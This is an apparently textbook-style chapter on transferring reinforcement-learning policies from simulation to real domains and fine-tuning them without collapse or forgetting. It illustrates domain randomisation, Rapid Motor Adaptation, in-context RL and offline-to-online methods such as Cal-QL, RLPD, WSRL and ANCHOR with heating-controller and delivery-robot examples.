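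Its experiments in grid worlds partly support the theory. Domain randomisation, the common practice of training on randomly varied environments, still produced agents with the wrong goal. Methods that seek out training environments with high regret were more robust, although they did not always find the policy that the theory calls for. Either approach can work only if the two goals lead to different behaviour in some training environments. For the heating controller, the engineer would have to include some simulated buildings where people work at night, and then check that the rooms are warm when those people arrive.

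## Preparing a policy before deployment so that it needs little new data

Adding buildings with night workers to the simulator is one example of a broader method. An engineer who doesn't know exactly what the new domain will be like can train the policy in many simulated domains that differ in the ways the real one might. The policy learns either to act cautiously enough to cope with all of them or to use its first observations to infer which kind of domain it is in. Both approaches aim at zero-shot transfer.

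### Domain randomisation step by step

Most of this work comes from robotics, where practice on real machines is slow and breaks them. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer*, describe the usual procedure:

1. Build a simulator and calibrate it against the real system, so that the remaining errors are small enough for randomisation to cover.
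2. List the parameters that are still uncertain, such as friction, mass or the look of objects, and choose a range for each.
3. At the start of every training episode, draw a new value for each parameter without telling the agent what it is.
4. Run an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm to find the policy with the highest average return over all these environments.
5. Install that policy without further training.

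In 2018, OpenAI trained a robot hand to manipulate objects this way, varying friction and the objects' appearance.

Deciding what to randomise takes judgement, and some choices make no difference. *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) reports that randomising the motor gains did not raise real-world success, and that policies trained with and without it did about equally well in simulation. Randomising the bicycle's starting velocity did help, because agents then discovered stable forward riding almost at once.

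The parameters also have to be physically possible in combination. Static friction, which resists the start of sliding, should not be lower than dynamic friction. The bicycle project found that its samples clustered where the two were equal, so it now draws dynamic friction first and then static friction from the part of the static range above that value.

### What wide and narrow ranges cost

Suppose a delivery robot must be able to stop within 1 metre. Braking from speed v takes a distance of v²/(2μg), where μ is the floor's friction coefficient and g is 9.8 m/s², so the highest safe speed is √(19.6μ). The real floor has μ = 0.4, so the robot could safely drive at 2.8 m/s, but the engineer doesn't know this. In training, the reward for a run is the robot's speed if it stops in time and −10 if it hits a wall. The policy has no memory and drives at the same speed on every floor.

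| Friction range in training | Speed the policy learns | Result on the real floor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.9 | 1.4 m/s | Stops, at half the possible speed |
| 0.35 to 0.45 | 2.6 m/s | Stops, at 94% of the possible speed |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 3.1 m/s | Needs 1.25 metres and hits the wall every time |

With the wide range, driving a little faster than 1.4 m/s would increase the reward on most floors, but crashes on the slipperiest ones would more than cancel the gain. The narrow range of 0.5 to 0.7 produces a faster policy, but it fails completely because the real value lies outside that range.

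The policy's caution also depends on the crash penalty. With a penalty of 2 instead of 10, the best policy for the wide range drives at about 1.85 m/s and crashes on 9% of the simulated floors. Maximising average return allows crashes whenever the gain from extra speed outweighs the penalties. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) describes ordinary domain randomisation as practical but prone to unsafe behaviour, and proposes a pessimistic version with provable safety guarantees.

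### When theory guarantees a small loss

The robot would do much better with a memory. It could drive its first run at 1.4 m/s, measure how quickly the brakes slow it (3.9 m/s² on this floor), calculate the friction coefficient μ, and drive at 2.8 m/s from then on. Compared with the best policy for this floor, it would lose 1.4 only on the first run, while the policy without a memory loses 1.4 on every run, or 1,400 after 1,000 runs.

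Chen and colleagues prove a general version of this. They model the simulator as a set of M environments and assume that the real one is among them. Each training episode uses one of them, chosen uniformly at random, and lasts H steps with a reward of at most 1 per step. As in the epistemic POMDP of Ghosh and colleagues, the agent doesn't know which environment it is in, so the policy with the highest average return generally depends on the whole history. The sim-to-real gap is how much less return this policy gets in the real environment than the best policy for that environment.

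The proof starts from any policy that loses at most C in each of the M environments, so its losses add up to at most MC. The policy from domain randomisation has the highest average return, so its losses can't add up to more than that. No loss is negative, so its loss in the real environment is at most MC. A good policy for this comparison can be constructed if every two environments clearly differ in at least one state and action. It visits those states, tries those actions, uses what happens to rule out environments until one is left, and then acts optimally.

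In that case, the gap grows only with powers of the logarithm of H. If some environments are nearly alike, the policy may never tell them apart, and the bound becomes

gap ≤ constant × D · √(M³ · H · log(MH))

Here D is the average number of steps the agent needs to get from any state to any other. The gap now grows roughly with the square root of H, so the loss per step shrinks as the task gets longer. In the worst case, every policy has a gap of at least order √(DMH). A policy without memory can lose a fixed amount at every step.

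The guarantee fails if some states are impossible to leave, since the agent may make an irreversible mistake before it has worked out which environment it is in. If the set of environments is infinite, as with a continuous range of friction values, the guarantee also requires a good share of the simulated environments to behave much like the real one.

The bound is more useful for showing how the loss grows than for predicting its size. With M = 10, D = 10 and the constant set to 1, the bound falls below the maximum possible return only when H exceeds about 1.7 million steps. That many steps take less than five hours for a robot acting 100 times a second, but 47 years for a heating controller that acts every 15 minutes.

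### Fitting the range to a small real dataset

Part of that looseness comes from giving every simulated environment the same probability. The engineer often has some records from the real system, such as a few weeks of temperatures under the old thermostat. Offline domain randomisation uses them to choose the distribution of parameters before training begins. It is a form of system identification, which estimates a system's parameters from its recorded behaviour, but it produces a distribution instead of a single estimate.

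Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, analyse a version that fits a normal distribution p to the recorded transitions by maximum likelihood. It chooses the p that maximises

Σ log E[P_ξ(s′ | s, a)], with ξ drawn from p and the sum taken over the recorded transitions

Here ξ is a set of simulator parameters and P_ξ(s′ | s, a) is the probability of the recorded outcome in the simulator with those parameters. Fickinger and colleagues prove that the fitted distribution converges to the true parameters as the dataset grows, provided that the simulator can represent the true system and the records contain enough information to distinguish it from the alternatives. For example, temperatures from July don't show how fast a building loses heat in January. With incomplete records, the method finds only the set of distributions that explain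 the data equally well.

The fitted distribution also improves the bounds of Chen and colleagues. The factor M appears in their argument because uniform randomisation gives the real environment a probability of 1/M. If fitting raises this probability to one half, the factor falls from M to 2. The table shows only the dependence on M and H.

| Set of M simulated environments | Gap with uniform randomisation | Gap with fitted randomisation |
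|---|---|---|
| Every two clearly differ somewhere | M³ log(MH) | M² log(MH) |
| Some may be nearly alike | √(M³H log(MH)) | √(MH log(MH)) |

In the heating example, if the real building is assigned a probability of one half, the bound becomes informative after about 53,000 steps, or a year and a half, instead of 47 years. These guarantees hold once the dataset is large enough, but they don't include the required size.

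With little data, the spread of the fitted distribution may shrink to almost nothing while its average is still wrong. The delivery robot would then train on a narrow range that misses the real floor. Fickinger and colleagues therefore add a reward for keeping the distribution wide, and compare this version with DROPO, an existing method, on a simulated robot arm with four unknown masses. With 20 recorded trajectories, the error in the estimated masses was 6.19 kg for DROPO and 1.44 kg for the new version. With 40, the errors were 3.35 kg and 2.28 kg, so the new version still beat DROPO but did worse than it had with less data.

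This is weak evidence that the method helps in practice. The search range for every mass was centred on its true value, so a guess at the midpoint would have had no error. The comparison also measured the accuracy of the estimated masses, not the return of a policy trained with them.

### Inferring the conditions from recent history

A policy can also do the fitting itself while it acts. Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) introduced such a method, Rapid Motor Adaptation (RMA), for a 12 kg four-legged robot. They trained the policy in two phases, both in simulation.

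In the first phase, the policy learns to walk by reinforcement learning, using information that a real robot lacks. It receives 17 numbers describing the robot's body and surroundings, including friction, payload, motor strength and terrain height. A small network compresses these into 8 numbers, and the policy learns to adjust its gait to them. Training took 1.2 billion simulated steps, or about a day on a desktop computer with one graphics processor.

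In the second phase, a separate adaptation module learns to estimate the 8 numbers from the robot's states and actions over the last 50 time steps, or half a second. The correct values are available in simulation, so this is ordinary supervised learning, and it took three hours. Kumar and colleagues collected the training data while the robot walked using the module's own imperfect estimates, because data from perfect walking would not have included stumbling. Behaviour cloning has the same weakness, which DAgger addresses.

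The robot has no practice period after installation. The module updates its estimate ten times a second, and the policy acts a hundred times a second. On an oily plastic sheet, the estimate changed when the feet began to slip, and the gait recovered. An earlier method needed four to eight minutes of walking data in each new setting, and a robot that can't yet walk there may damage itself while collecting that data.

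In simulated tests where the conditions kept changing, the success rates were as follows.

| Method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Domain randomisation, one policy for all conditions | 62.4% |
| Estimating the physical parameters directly | 56.5% |
| Rapid Motor Adaptation | 73.5% |
| The same policy, given the true values | 76.2% |

Kumar and colleagues call the randomised policy very conservative, which matches the delivery robot at 1.4 m/s. The adaptation module recovered about 80% of what that policy lost by not knowing the conditions. Estimating the physical parameters did worse, probably because different causes can have the same effect. For example, a heavy load and weak motors can both make the legs lag behind their commands. The 8 numbers only need to describe how the gait should change.

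The real robot crossed sand, mud and tall grass without a failure. It crossed an oily patch in 90% of runs and managed a staircase on a hiking trail in 70%. Many of these results come from few trials. Indoors, each method had five attempts per task, so an 80% success rate is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 30% to 99%.

The length of the history has to suit the system. *Adapting Rapid Motor Adaptation for Bipedal Robots* (2022) uses about two seconds of history for a two-legged robot. For a heating controller, 50 steps would cover half a day, which is probably the minimum needed to capture a building cooling overnight.

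### Learning how to explore

The adaptation module relies only on what happens while the robot walks. Some unknowns, such as which of two valves heats the meeting room, stay hidden unless the agent deliberately tests for them. Meta-reinforcement learning trains an agent on many tasks so that it becomes good at learning a new one, including deciding what to try first. If the agent learns the new task in its memory, without weight updates, researchers call this in-context reinforcement learning.

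*RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) uses a recurrent network, whose internal state carries information between steps and between episodes of the same task. The network receives its observations, its last action, the reward and a signal that marks the end of an episode. An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm slowly adjusts the weights across many tasks, while the network learns quickly within each task by updating its state.

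The network learns to explore without being programmed to. As *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, its objective is the total reward over several episodes of the same task, so finding out early how the task works increases the reward in later episodes. An agent trained to maximize the return of each episode separately would have much less reason to use an episode to explore.

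Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, get a similar result without letting the network act during its training. They first run an ordinary learning algorithm separately on many tasks and save each complete learning history, from the clumsy start to the competent end. Then they train a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict the next action from the history before it:

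loss = −Σ log P(aₜ | history up to t, current observation)

The history must span several episodes. The recorded agent kept improving, so the transformer can predict its actions accurately only by learning how experience leads to better actions. A transformer trained only on expert behaviour has no examples of improvement to copy, and it did poorly when Laskin and colleagues tested it on a ten-armed bandit.

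At deployment the history starts empty, so the first episodes are mostly a search. One test environment is a dark room of 81 squares with a hidden goal and episodes of 20 steps. The agent observes only its own position and learns where the goal is from the reward. Algorithm Distillation learned new tasks like this one in context, and it needed less data than the algorithm whose histories it was trained to imitate.

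DeepMind trained its Adaptive Agent, or AdA, on a much larger scale. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes a simulated three-dimensional world with more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks. Many have hidden rules, such as a yellow sphere and a black cube turning into other objects when they come close together. The agent gets up to six attempts at each training task, each lasting 10 to 40 seconds, and keeps its memory between attempts. An automatic curriculum discards tasks that are too easy or too hard and favours those with high estimated regret.

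On tasks that DeepMind had kept out of training, AdA experimented to find the hidden rules, found a solution and then refined it, all within minutes. In a study, human players who had practised in the same world adapted at a similar speed. The type of memory mattered, because plain recurrent networks of the kind used in RL² could not adapt to these tasks.

### A real robot arm that improves between attempts

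Until recently, most in-context reinforcement learning took place in simulation. *VLRLA* (Shi, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tests it on a real robot arm. The method freezes the weights of π0.5, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements, and adds a small network with a memory. This network takes the earlier attempts and their rewards as input and modifies π0.5's internal signals.

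The task was to put a piece of fruit into a bowl or onto a plate. The training data consisted of about 80 episodes in which a person operated the arm remotely and 60 more in which a person corrected a growing share of each attempt. The table shows successes out of 15 for each fruit, calculated from the published rates.

| | Apple | Starfruit | Grape | All 45 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 alone | 7 | 6 | 8 | 21 (47%) |
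| With memory, 1st episode | 6 | 4 | 9 | 19 (42%) |
| 2nd episode | 8 | 7 | 7 | 22 (49%) |
| 3rd episode | 8 | 9 | 10 | 27 (60%) |
| 4th episode | 9 | 10 | 9 | 28 (62%) |

The arm did slightly worse than the original model at first, when its memory was empty, but better by the third episode. Three earlier attempts are very little target data. However, the final gain of 7 successes in 45 is only about one and a half standard errors, so the fruit results alone could be due to chance. Shi and colleagues found similar patterns in other tasks. Over 25 runs, the arm also beat the original model with a pepper and a pot that were not in its training data. In another task, the arm was told to put a power adapter on "the plate" when there were two plates, and only the reward showed which was right. Its success rate rose quickly after the first episode.

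Simulated tests show that the memory is responsible. When Shi and colleagues erased it, the success rate stayed near zero. They obtained a jumpstart without changing the weights by loading the history of one run into another run of the same task with a different starting position. Success in the first episode rose from about 55% to 70% on one task and from 65% to 85% on another.

A policy that adapts without weight updates still needs data, but that data is collected before deployment. *From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation* (2026) makes this point about robot policies in general, and recommends reporting performance against the number of robot interactions used. For the fruit task, that number includes the 140 training episodes. Some of a policy's weights can also serve as its memory. *RoboTTT* (2026) describes a robot policy that stores its recent experience in "fast weights",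 which change as it acts, while its other weights stay fixed.

### Outside the training range

The main objection to all these methods is that a policy can adapt only to conditions like those it practised in. On an icy floor with μ = 0.05, the delivery robot with a memory makes its careful first run at 1.4 m/s, needs 2 metres to stop and hits the wall before it has measured anything. Kumar and colleagues themselves write that training should cover the conditions the robot will meet. In the simulated tests of Shi and colleagues, memory raised the average success rate by 17.6 percentage points on the six tasks the learning histories came from, but by only 7.3 points on six others.

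One approach is to train over a very wide range of conditions. A policy without a memory must then slow down for the worst floor, but one that can tell floors apart loses much less speed. Kumar and colleagues varied friction from 0.05 to 4.5, and DeepMind took the same idea further with 10⁴⁰ tasks. However, the unfamiliar tasks given to DeepMind's agent, AdA, took place in the same simulated world as its training.

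Another reply is that a policy can handle a new condition if the condition's effects are familiar. The four-legged robot never met sand, mud or stairs in simulation, but it did meet varied terrain and friction, which disturb its legs much as sinking or tripping does. It carried up to 12 kg, although its training loads stopped at 6 kg. This is the best evidence that adaptation can reach beyond the training ranges, but the robot sometimes failed after sudden drops on stairs, which it could not see.

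Laskin and colleagues offer another reply, that an agent can learn a general procedure for learning. They trained agents on bandits in which the rewards were usually under odd-numbered arms, then tested them on bandits that favored even-numbered arms. Algorithm Distillation coped with the change better than RL² did, possibly because it had copied a standard exploration rule that has no preference for odd numbers. But the bandits still had ten arms and allowed 100 tries, so this was a much smaller change than a move to a new building.

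Theoretical guarantees are weak if the real system lies outside the simulated family. Fickinger and colleagues show that the loss then includes a penalty proportional to H²Δ, where H is the task's length and Δ is the largest total variation distance between the real dynamics and the fitted ones. The simulation lemma has a similar quadratic dependence on length. For a task of 1,000 steps with Δ = 0.001, the penalty is as large as the highest possible return.

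An engineer can check the margin before installation by testing the policy beyond its training range. Kumar and colleagues did this on a modest scale, with loads of up to 7 kg and conditions that changed more than twice as often as in training. For the heating controller, the engineer could keep the leakiest simulated buildings out of training and measure how fast the return falls as buildings get leakier. A few weeks of records from the real building would then show whether any simulated building in the training range cools at the same rate. If none does, the engineer should widen the range and retrain before connecting the controller.

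## Continuing training in the new domain without losing what was learned

Widening the training range won't make the simulator exact, so the policy will still make some mistakes in the real building. Fine-tuning on transitions from the building should correct them, but in experiments performance often collapses as soon as fine-tuning starts, and some policies never recover.

Most of the evidence comes from offline-to-online reinforcement learning. In the offline phase, an algorithm trains a policy and a Q-function on a fixed dataset, such as two years of logs from a building's old thermostat. In the online phase, the agent acts and keeps learning from its own transitions. Both phases usually take place in the same environment, so these studies show the harm caused by the switch in data alone. Old data from a building with different dynamics adds a separate problem.

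### Why performance collapses when fine-tuning begins

A log contains only the actions that the old controller took. For any other action the Q-function has to guess, and the max in the learning target picks out the guesses that are too high. An agent that is acting would try such an action, get a poor reward and lower its estimate, but an offline algorithm can't. Conservative Q-learning (CQL), a standard offline algorithm, therefore adds a penalty to its loss:

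loss = TD loss + α × (average Q of the policy's own actions − average Q of the recorded actions)

Minimising this loss lowers the values of actions that the policy favours but the log does not contain. The coefficient α sets how strong this pessimism is.

Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data* how the pessimism causes harm once the agent starts to act. The agent soon encounters states and actions that the log barely covers. Their values are low only because the penalty pushed them down, but the learning targets are computed as if these values were estimates of real returns.

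Suppose the controller picks half power, receives a reward of 0 and reaches a state whose best action has a true value of 10, but the pessimistic Q-function's estimate for that action is 2. With γ = 0.99, the learning target is 0 + 0.99 × 2 = 1.98, when it should be 9.9. If the estimate for half power starts at the correct value of 9.9, the TD error is −7.92, and a learning rate of 0.1 lowers the estimate to 9.11. The agent has few new transitions, so it soon samples this one again, and after seven updates the estimate is 5.77. If the estimate for full power in the original state is 6.0, the controller now chooses full power there, even though half power never led to a bad outcome.

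The best value in this state has dropped from 9.9 to 6.0, so the targets for the states that lead there drop too. Zhou and colleagues call this a downward spiral. Leaving CQL's penalty on during fine-tuning makes the spiral worse, because with so few new transitions nearly every action is unfamiliar and keeps losing value. The agent can correct the estimate of 2 only by returning to that state and learning from what follows, and by then the policy may no longer go there.

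In experiments by Zhou and colleagues, the TD error on new transitions stayed small because the Q-function fitted its own wrong targets well, so an engineer watching only that error would see nothing wrong. The TD error on the old data grew, and it grew more as the share of old data in each training batch fell from 25% to zero.

Zhou and colleagues tested fine-tuning without the old data in kitchen-partial, a simulated task in which a robot arm has to do four jobs, such as opening a microwave and moving a kettle. CQL's success rate fell to nearly 0% at once and did not recover. The same happened with implicit Q-learning (IQL), which avoids evaluating actions outside the dataset. IQL has no explicit penalty, so CQL's penalty can't be the only cause. The success rate of Cal-QL, which was designed for fine-tuning, also dropped at first. It recovered but struggled to improve on its pretrained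 level.

Zhou and colleagues call an initial drop in performance "unlearning", whether or not the agent recovers, and reserve "forgetting" for damage that makes recovery nearly impossible. Some unlearning may be unavoidable, because when the reward comes only on success, a slight change in the policy's actions can lose the whole reward.

Keeping the old data in the training batches prevents the worst of this forgetting, but it can slow learning. In three environments, pretrained agents that continued with Cal-QL and the old data learned substantially more slowly than agents that started from random weights with the same data in their buffers. Pretraining apparently gave no benefit in these cases, so later methods change how the online phase begins.

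### Four algorithms for the switch

Cal-QL limits the pessimism before fine-tuning starts. *Cal-QL* (2023) is a modification of CQL that replaces Q in the first half of the penalty with

max(Q, V_ref)

Here V_ref is the return that a reference policy earned from the same state. For the old thermostat, an engineer can calculate it by summing the discounted rewards logged after that state. Once an action's value falls to V_ref, the max no longer depends on Q, so the penalty stops lowering it. If the thermostat earned 8 from the next state in the example, the unfamiliar action's value would settle near 8 instead of 2. The target for half power would then be 7.92, and the controller would still choose half power over full power, which is valued at 6.0. During fine-tuning, Cal-QL draws half of each batch from the old data and half from the new.

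RLPD, short for reinforcement learning with prior data, skips pretraining altogether. The algorithm in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2023) runs as follows:

1. Give the policy and a large set of Q-networks random weights.
2. Put the old data in one buffer and leave another empty for new transitions.
3. Act, and store each new transition.
4. After each action, make several updates, each on a batch drawn half from the old buffer and half from the new one.

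The even split matters most at the beginning. Two years of thermostat logs hold about 70,000 transitions, and one day in the building adds 96. If the agent pooled them, only about one in three batches of 256 would contain a new transition, whereas with the even split every batch contains 128. *SERL* (2024), a software package for training real robots, is built on RLPD and lists layer normalisation as its other main ingredient. Layer normalisation rescales the signals inside the Q-networks, which limits extreme estimates for unfamiliar actions. RLPD has no pretrained behaviour to lose but also no jumpstart, so a heating controller trained this way would spend its first days choosing almost at random.

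*Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning* (2022) has a competent guide policy act for the first h steps of each episode, and a new policy that is still learning finishes it. Once the two together reach a chosen level of performance, h shrinks. In a heating day of 96 steps, the old thermostat might run the first 88 and the new policy the last 8 (two hours). When the days go well enough, the new policy takes over at step 80, then at step 72, and so on. It therefore learns the end of the task first, always starting from a state that a competent controller has reached. A variant picks the handover point at random instead. The guide can be any controller, since the method doesn't need its Q-function.

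Zhou and colleagues' Warm-Start RL (WSRL) keeps the pretrained policy and its Q-function but discards the old data. For the first 5,000 steps, the agent acts with the frozen policy and only stores the transitions. It then trains the policy and Q-function with Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), an ordinary online algorithm without pessimism, making four updates per step. Like RLPD, WSRL uses a set of Q-networks, here ten, and layer normalisation.

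The stored transitions record what happened after the policy's own choices. In the worked example, the buffer would already hold what happened after the state valued at 2, so the agent could raise that value while updating the value of half power. Zhou and colleagues found that 5,000 fresh transitions worked better than the same number from the old dataset. Without the warm-up, performance was worse or varied much more between runs. Continuing with Cal-QL after the warm-up was much slower than switching to SAC.

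In seven simulated tasks, WSRL did clearly better overall than the other methods when none of them could use old data. Zhou and colleagues strengthened one of those methods, Jump-Start RL, by starting its new policy from the pretrained weights. This version matched WSRL at controlling a robot hand but did significantly worse in mazes and kitchens, probably because it discards the Q-function. WSRL also usually did better than methods that kept the old data, including RLPD.

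Zhou and colleagues also tested it on a real robot arm that had to fit a block with pegs into a frame. After pretraining on 17,000 transitions, the policy succeeded in 13 of 20 trials. After 11 minutes of warm-up and 7 minutes of training, it succeeded in all 20. A difference that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. SERL, given the same data, succeeded in none of 20 trials after 50 minutes.

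The 5,000 warm-up steps take the heating controller 52 days. That is tolerable if the frozen policy is already acceptable, since the building runs on it during that time. A later method in *Online Pre-Training for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds a phase of 25,000 steps between pretraining and fine-tuning, which would take the same controller about 260 days.

### Keeping the policy or keeping the data

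WSRL doesn't always outperform RLPD. RLPD does much better in a simulated task where a robot hand has to move an object to a target, while WSRL does better in a large maze. Li, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the outcome depends on whether the pretrained policy or the old dataset is better. They compare the average return the policy earns when it acts with the average return of the recorded episodes.

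They split the best performance that fine-tuning reaches into three parts:

best = prior + stability + plasticity

The prior is the higher of the pretrained policy's average return and the dataset's average return. Stability is the lowest performance during fine-tuning minus the prior, so it is zero or negative. Plasticity is the best performance minus the lowest. Suppose the pretrained policy earns 60 and the dataset averages 40. Fine-tuning first drops the return to 35 and then raises it to 90. The prior is 60, stability is 35 − 60 = −25 and plasticity is 90 − 35 = 55. The three sum to 90, the best performance. A more conservative method might never fall below 55 but climb only to 75, which gives 60 − 5 + 20 = 75.

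The equation holds for any numbers, because the lowest point cancels out. Experiments can instead test the claim that a method should protect whichever source is better, the policy or the dataset. Methods that stay close to the policy should perform best when it is clearly better, and methods that keep replaying the dataset should perform best when the dataset is clearly better. If the two are about equal, the choice of method should matter little.

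Li and colleagues tested these predictions in 63 settings, pairing each of 21 combinations of task and dataset with three pretraining algorithms, and ran 10 seeds per setting. In each setting, they compared the best method that protects the policy with the best method that replays the data. Returns are on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 1 is expert, and they counted a gap between the two methods as real only if it clearly exceeded 0.05.

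| Result of fine-tuning | Policy was better (32 settings) | About equal (8) | Dataset was better (23) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting the policy won | 24 | 2 | 1 |
| No significant difference | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| Replaying the data won | 2 | 4 | 19 |

The framework was right in 45 settings and predicted the opposite result in 3. In the other 15, either the prediction or the result was a tie. By comparison, always protecting the policy would have been right in 27 settings, and always replaying the data in 25. The framework did worst in the middle column, where it was right in only 2 of 8 cases, although most of those gaps were small. Raising the margin from 0.05 to 0.1 reduces the number of correct predictions to 37.

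The comparison has to use the policy that was actually trained, because the same dataset can lead to either answer. On the kitchen-partial data, which averages 0.59, Cal-QL's policy earned 0.76, so the comparison correctly favoured protecting the policy. Behaviour cloning's policy earned only 0.22 on the same data, so the comparison favoured protecting the dataset instead. Comparing the policy and dataset by the Q-function rather than by real returns gave the right prediction in 51% of settings and the opposite one in 30%.

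For an engineer, the results give this procedure:

1. Average the returns of the recorded episodes.
2. Run the pretrained policy frozen for a while and average its returns under similar conditions. A policy that ran in May will look better than a thermostat log from January whatever its quality.
3. If the policy is clearly better, keep the transitions from the frozen run as the warm-up and continue with ordinary online learning on new data. Among the 32 settings of this kind, the warm-up did better than keeping the offline algorithm's penalty in 27. The penalty won only when the policy was already close to the best possible.
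4. If the dataset is clearly better, keep it and draw half of every batch from it. Restarting from random weights did better than keeping the pretrained ones in 13 of 23 such settings, so it is worth considering when there is time to relearn.
5. If they are about equal, keep both the old data and the offline penalty. This combination had the highest average gain in the 8 settings, though the results varied too much to make it a firm rule.

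The best method also depends on how many training steps are available. Where the policy was better than the dataset, restarting from random weights with the old data left agents on average 0.03 below the prior after 50,000 steps, but 0.40 above it after 500,000. Where the dataset was better than the policy, no method came near the dataset's average within 50,000 steps. Keeping both the old data and the penalty worked best at that point, but its best performance was still 0.37 below the prior. An engineer in that position with only a year of 15-minute steps, or about 35,000, would do better to leave the old controller running.

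All 63 settings used old data from the same environment where the agent was fine-tuned. For a building, the equivalent is its own thermostat log. If the log comes from another building, its average return is a poor guide to how useful it is in the new one.

### Skills that fade before the agent needs them

A policy can also lose abilities for a reason unrelated to pessimistic values. Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, divide a task's states into those the agent visits early in fine-tuning and those it reaches only later. Updates on the early states change weights that also determine behaviour in the later ones. Because the agent isn't visiting the later states, it collects no data there that could correct the damage.

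For example, an engineer might install a heating controller in April that handled frost well in simulation. By December it has made about 23,000 decisions, almost all in mild weather, and the training updates may have erased what it learned about frost without lowering its returns over the summer.

Wołczyk and colleagues identify two common forms of the problem. In a state coverage gap, the pretrained policy is good at the later part of a task but has never seen the beginning. In an imperfect cloning gap, the policy copies an expert with small errors. These errors stop it from reaching the later states, so it forgets what it learned about them while correcting its early mistakes.

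They tested four known ways of retaining skills, each of which they applied to the policy and not to the Q-function:

- Behaviour cloning stores states from the pretraining data and penalises the new policy for departing from the old one there. The penalty is the average over stored states of KL(π_old(s) ‖ π_new(s)). The KL divergence is a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and it is zero when they are identical.
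- Kickstarting uses the same penalty, but on the states that the new policy currently visits.
- Elastic weight consolidation penalises changes to the weights themselves: Σ Fᵢ(θ_old,ᵢ − θᵢ)², where Fᵢ estimates how much weight i matters to the old behaviour.
- Episodic memory keeps old transitions in the replay buffer.

NetHack, a dungeon game with randomly generated levels, is an example of a cloning gap. The pretrained model had learned from 115 billion recorded steps of play by a rule-based program. It scored about 5,000 points, the best result for a neural network at the time, but rarely left the first level. Ordinary fine-tuning made it worse, and it didn't recover. With kickstarting it scored over 10,000. Behaviour cloning also beat the old record, while elastic weight consolidation did poorly.

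In the robot task, a simulated arm had to hammer in a nail, push an object, pull a bolt out of a wall and push an object around a wall, all in one episode. The task had a coverage gap because the pretrained policy could do only the last two stages. Ordinary fine-tuning performed almost the same as training from scratch, because the policy lost both skills while learning the first two stages. With behaviour cloning, it completed all four stages 80% of the time, which requires a success rate of about 95% per stage. Episodic memory came second and elastic weight consolidation third.

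Kickstarting failed completely on the robot-arm task because it made the arm imitate the old policy at the hammering stage, which the old policy could not perform. It worked in NetHack because the old policy was a reasonable guide nearly everywhere. Even there, it had difficulty preserving the skill of solving puzzles on certain deep levels, since the agent encountered none of those puzzles at the start of fine-tuning. Behaviour cloning preserved that skill because it trains on stored states whether or not the agent currently visits them.

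| Situation | Method to try | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The old policy is decent everywhere but not quite right | Kickstarting, then behaviour cloning | Imitating it on current states does little harm |
| The old policy is good only in states that come later | Behaviour cloning on those states | It leaves the agent free to learn the early states |
| The algorithm learns from a replay buffer | Episodic memory is also possible | Old transitions go into the buffer unchanged |
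| No old data is available, or computing is scarce | Elastic weight consolidation | It needs only the old weights and their importance |

The heating controller has a coverage gap, so it should rehearse stored frosty days all summer. Rehearsing mild days could do harm if the source policy handled them badly. Wołczyk and colleagues warn that retention stops a policy from improving in states where its old behaviour was poor, and that these states can be hard to identify.

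### Holding the policy near its starting point

Two papers from late 2026 cast doubt on the idea that repairing the Q-function is enough to prevent the early collapse. In *ANCHOR*, Cho, Im and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiments without old data and varied the warm-up length, the number of updates per step, the learning rates and the network size, but none of these changes reliably prevented the collapse. Penalising the Q-function for moving away from its pretrained version slowed that movement, but performance still collapsed. *Freeze, Don't Clone* (2026) rules out another possible cause, the optimiser, which carries over running averages of past gradients from pretraining. Resetting these averages at the switch rescued none of the six cases tested. The failure was instead associated with continuing to train the policy to imitate recorded actions after the old data had gone. Such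 an agent is presumably copying its own recent mistakes.

Cho and colleagues tie the new policy to a frozen copy of the pretrained one instead. The policy maximises

average Q − β × KL(π_new ‖ π_old)

over the states in the new replay buffer. The weight β starts at β₀ and falls in a straight line to zero over T steps: β = β₀ × max(1 − t/T, 0). The best policy under this objective, if the network could represent any policy, would choose each action with a probability proportional to π_old × exp(Q/β).

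Suppose the old policy chose half power 90% of the time and full power 10%, and the spiral has left their Q-values at 5 and 6. Without an anchor, the controller would switch to full power entirely. With β = 1, the weights are 0.9 × e⁵ and 0.1 × e⁶, so it still picks half power 77% of the time, which leaves time for the error in the values to show up. With β = 0.2, it picks half power only 6% of the time. A suitable β depends on the size of the Q-values, so an engineer can't simply copy one from another task.

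Cho and colleagues compared the methods without old data on six simulated tasks, with five seeds each. The early drop is the starting success rate minus the lowest success rate in the first 100,000 steps.

| Method | Success before fine-tuning | Early drop | Success after 400,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANCHOR | 46% | 12 points | 96% |
| WSRL | 45% | 37 points | 84% |
| Cal-QL | 44% | 35 points | 69% |
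| CQL | 41% | 39 points | 62% |
| IQL | 28% | 24 points | 19% |

IQL's small drop is misleading because its score was lower to begin with. The kitchen tasks show the anchor's benefit most clearly. On kitchen-partial, WSRL started at 73% and dropped by 68 points despite its warm-up, while ANCHOR started at 70% and dropped by 6. WSRL then recovered to 93%, which agrees with Zhou and colleagues' report of a quick recovery after some unlearning. A 68-point drop would still rule WSRL out where rooms have to stay warm throughout training.

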